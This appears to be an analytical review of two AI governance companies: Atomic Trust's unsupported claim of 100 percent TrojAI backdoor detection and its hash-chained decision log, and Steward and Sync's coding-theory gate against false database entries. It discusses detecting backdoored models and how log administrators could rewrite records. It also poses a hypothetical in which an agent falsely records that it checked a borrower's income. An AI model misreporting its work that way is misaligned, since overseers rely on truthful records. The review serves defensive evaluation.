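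A TrojAI detector examines a finished model and estimates the probability that it contains a backdoor. NIST's *Results* describes the leaderboard's performance measures, which don't include "percent detected." The main one is cross-entropy, the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the detector gave to the correct answer. A perfect detector scores 0, and one that always outputs 50 percent scores 0.69. The best entry in NIST's *TrojAI Round 1 Completion*, from 2020, scored 0.22. It also had a ROC-AUC of 0.97, which means it would rank a random backdoored model above a random clean one about 97 percent of the time.

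NIST warns that a result applies only to the dataset used in the test. This matters because a technique that works on image models often fails on language models, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026). The report calls today's largest models "an unsolved security challenge", so a perfect result on them would be a major advance.

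Atomic Trust repeats its claim of 100 percent detection on several pages without giving the TrojAI round, the number of models or the false alarm rate. A detector that flags every model also finds 100 percent of the backdoors. Even with no false alarms, a detector that caught every backdoor in 50 models could still have a miss rate of up to 6 percent. IARPA doesn't name the company among its main contractors, but this is weak evidence against the claim because the program shared its datasets and ran a public leaderboard. The site also doesn't explain how scoring an agent's behavior would reveal a backdoor before anything triggers it.

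### Other credentials, and a useful log

The home page describes the company's research as "Published. Peer-Reviewed. Proven." The only place of publication it names is Zenodo, a public repository that doesn't require peer review. If a journal has reviewed the work, the company could easily name it. Of the 48 patent filings the company advertises, 46 are provisional applications, which the US patent office doesn't examine.

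The company's pages also give different dates for its discovery of the conservation law. The home page says early 2025, and *We Believe AI Governance Should Be a Science* says the first quarter of 2024. The date doesn't affect whether the product works, but a company that sells verifiable records should have a dated record of its own discovery.

The most credible part of the product is its log of agents' decisions. The software calculates a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of each record and stores it in the next record. If someone later changes record 1,847, its hash no longer matches the copy in record 1,848. This is a standard technique, and the home page correctly calls the log "tamper-evident". The page also calls it "tamper-proof", which is wrong because the hashes reveal changes but don't prevent them.

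Someone who controls the whole log could change record 1,847 and recalculate every later fingerprint. The privacy policy says that these records stay on the customer's own computers, so the customer's administrators might be able to do this. Digital signatures help if the administrators don't hold the signing key. The customer could also send the latest fingerprint to an outside auditor every day. Neither measure shows that a record was true, so if an agent falsely records that it checked a borrower's income, the log will preserve the false statement.

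The home page invites customers to move to "trust guarantees", but under the terms of service the product comes "as is", without warranties. Such disclaimers are normal for software, but the same paragraph also cites the 1,026 proofs, which a customer could mistake for a promise to pay if the product fails.

### Steward and Sync's wall

Steward and Sync's *Probability Is Not a Wall* (2026) begins with the reasonable complaint that most AI safety tools catch errors at some rate, so some get through. The company says it has built a gate between AI systems and important databases that makes wrong entries impossible instead of unlikely. It wants certainty about "this instance, this record, this fact".

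The mathematics comes from error-correcting codes, which protect messages from noise. Suppose a sensor sends 000 when a valve is closed and 111 when it is open. If noise changes 000 to 010, the receiver can detect the error because 010 isn't a permitted message. Turning one permitted message into the other requires changing three digits, so the code has a minimum distance of 3. A code with minimum distance d can detect up to d − 1 errors.

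Steward and Sync says it has proved exact minimum distances for a family of codes that mathematicians hadn't understood well. Its monograph labels each claim by the support it has. "Certified" means a complete proof or a check of every case within a stated scope, "bounded replay" means a check over a limited range, and "probe only" means exploratory evidence. "Design lane" marks engineering that needs separate validation. The company also reports where its main result fails. An upper limit on the distance holds in some number systems but not in arithmetic modulo 16.

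The company says it tested all 13,841,287,201 starting points, or seeds, for the prime number 7. That is 49⁶, the number of ways to fill six positions with integers modulo 49, so the figure is consistent with a complete search. But the company claims the result for every odd prime, and there are infinitely many, so it also needs a general proof. In May 2026 two journals were reviewing the work.

The gate uses this mathematics to decide whether to allow a change. It represents a system's current state and the proposed new state as lists of numbers, calculates the distance between them and compares it with a fixed threshold. Whole-number arithmetic gives the same answer on every computer, so the decision is repeatable. The company also promises computers whose outputs "carry a mathematical guarantee about their own validity".

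This conclusion depends on two meanings of "valid". In coding theory, a valid message is one on the list of permitted messages, but a hospital needs records that are true. Suppose, to use a simpler distance than the company's, that the gate allows an update if it changes no more than two fields of a patient's record. The patient weighs 80 kilograms, but an AI assistant misreads a note and enters 60. Entering either weight changes only one field, so the gate always accepts it. A more sophisticated distance wouldn't help, because the gate only compares the old record with the proposed one and has no access to the patient's actual weight.

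Error-correcting codes don't face this problem because they treat the sender's message as correct and protect it in transit. When an AI system makes something up, the message is wrong from the start. Similarly, the last digit of a credit card number catches most typing errors, but it doesn't show that the card belongs to the person using it.

The company says that a hallucination that doesn't fit the required format is "physically unable to become a recorded fact". A hallucination that does fit could still be recorded, and the company comes close to acknowledging this gap when it describes AI output as "well-formed, internally consistent, occasionally fabricated". Its software also checks each proposed action against policy, context and risk, which may stop some false entries. But those checks can make mistakes, so the product would still have an error rate.

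Parts of the gate could still be valuable. The company criticizes systems that don't tie an approval to the exact instruction the computer carries out. If a manager approves a $500 payment, an agent shouldn't be able to send $5,000 under the same approval. Ordinary hashes and signatures can prevent this, whether or not the new results on codes are correct. Refusing an action when its approval has expired is also good practice.

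Steward and Sync says its gate has "no administrative bypass". But its list of unfinished work includes "quorum and HSM custody", which means requiring several people to approve the use of a signing key and keeping the key in special hardware. Until that is ready, one administrator with access to the key might be able to authorize an action alone. The company deserves credit for publishing the list, which also shows that no customer had deployed the product yet.

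### What would change the verdicts

Neither company adequately supports its main claim, but Steward and Sync's fault is narrower. Its results on codes may well be correct, and it accurately describes its papers as under review. However, it uses those results to support a claim about true records. Atomic Trust presents a rule it chose as a law it discovered, and it omits the details readers need to judge its detection rate and displayed theorems.

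To support the comparison with energy, Atomic Trust would have to measure reliability without using its own scores, such as by the share of tasks each agent completes correctly, and show that total reliability stays constant in groups of agents that don't follow its rule. It is unlikely to stay constant, because a better language model can improve every agent at once. The company could more plausibly show that its scores predict failures. If agents with low scores made several times as many mistakes over the next three months as those with high scores, customers would have a good reason to use the scores within one group. Comparing groups of different sizes would need a separate test. The Lean files and a full report of the TrojAI test would answer most of the other questions.

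Steward and Sync could test its gate on 500 true and 500 false updates, all in the correct format, and publish how many of each it accepted. If the gate rejected nearly all the false updates and few of the true ones, the verdict would change, though the company would still have to explain how the gate distinguished them. The gate might, for example, compare a patient's weight with a reading taken directly from the scale. The company could then accurately advertise that "every recorded weight matches the scale". To test the claim about administrators, the company could give outside security experts an administrator's account and challenge them to write an unauthorized record.
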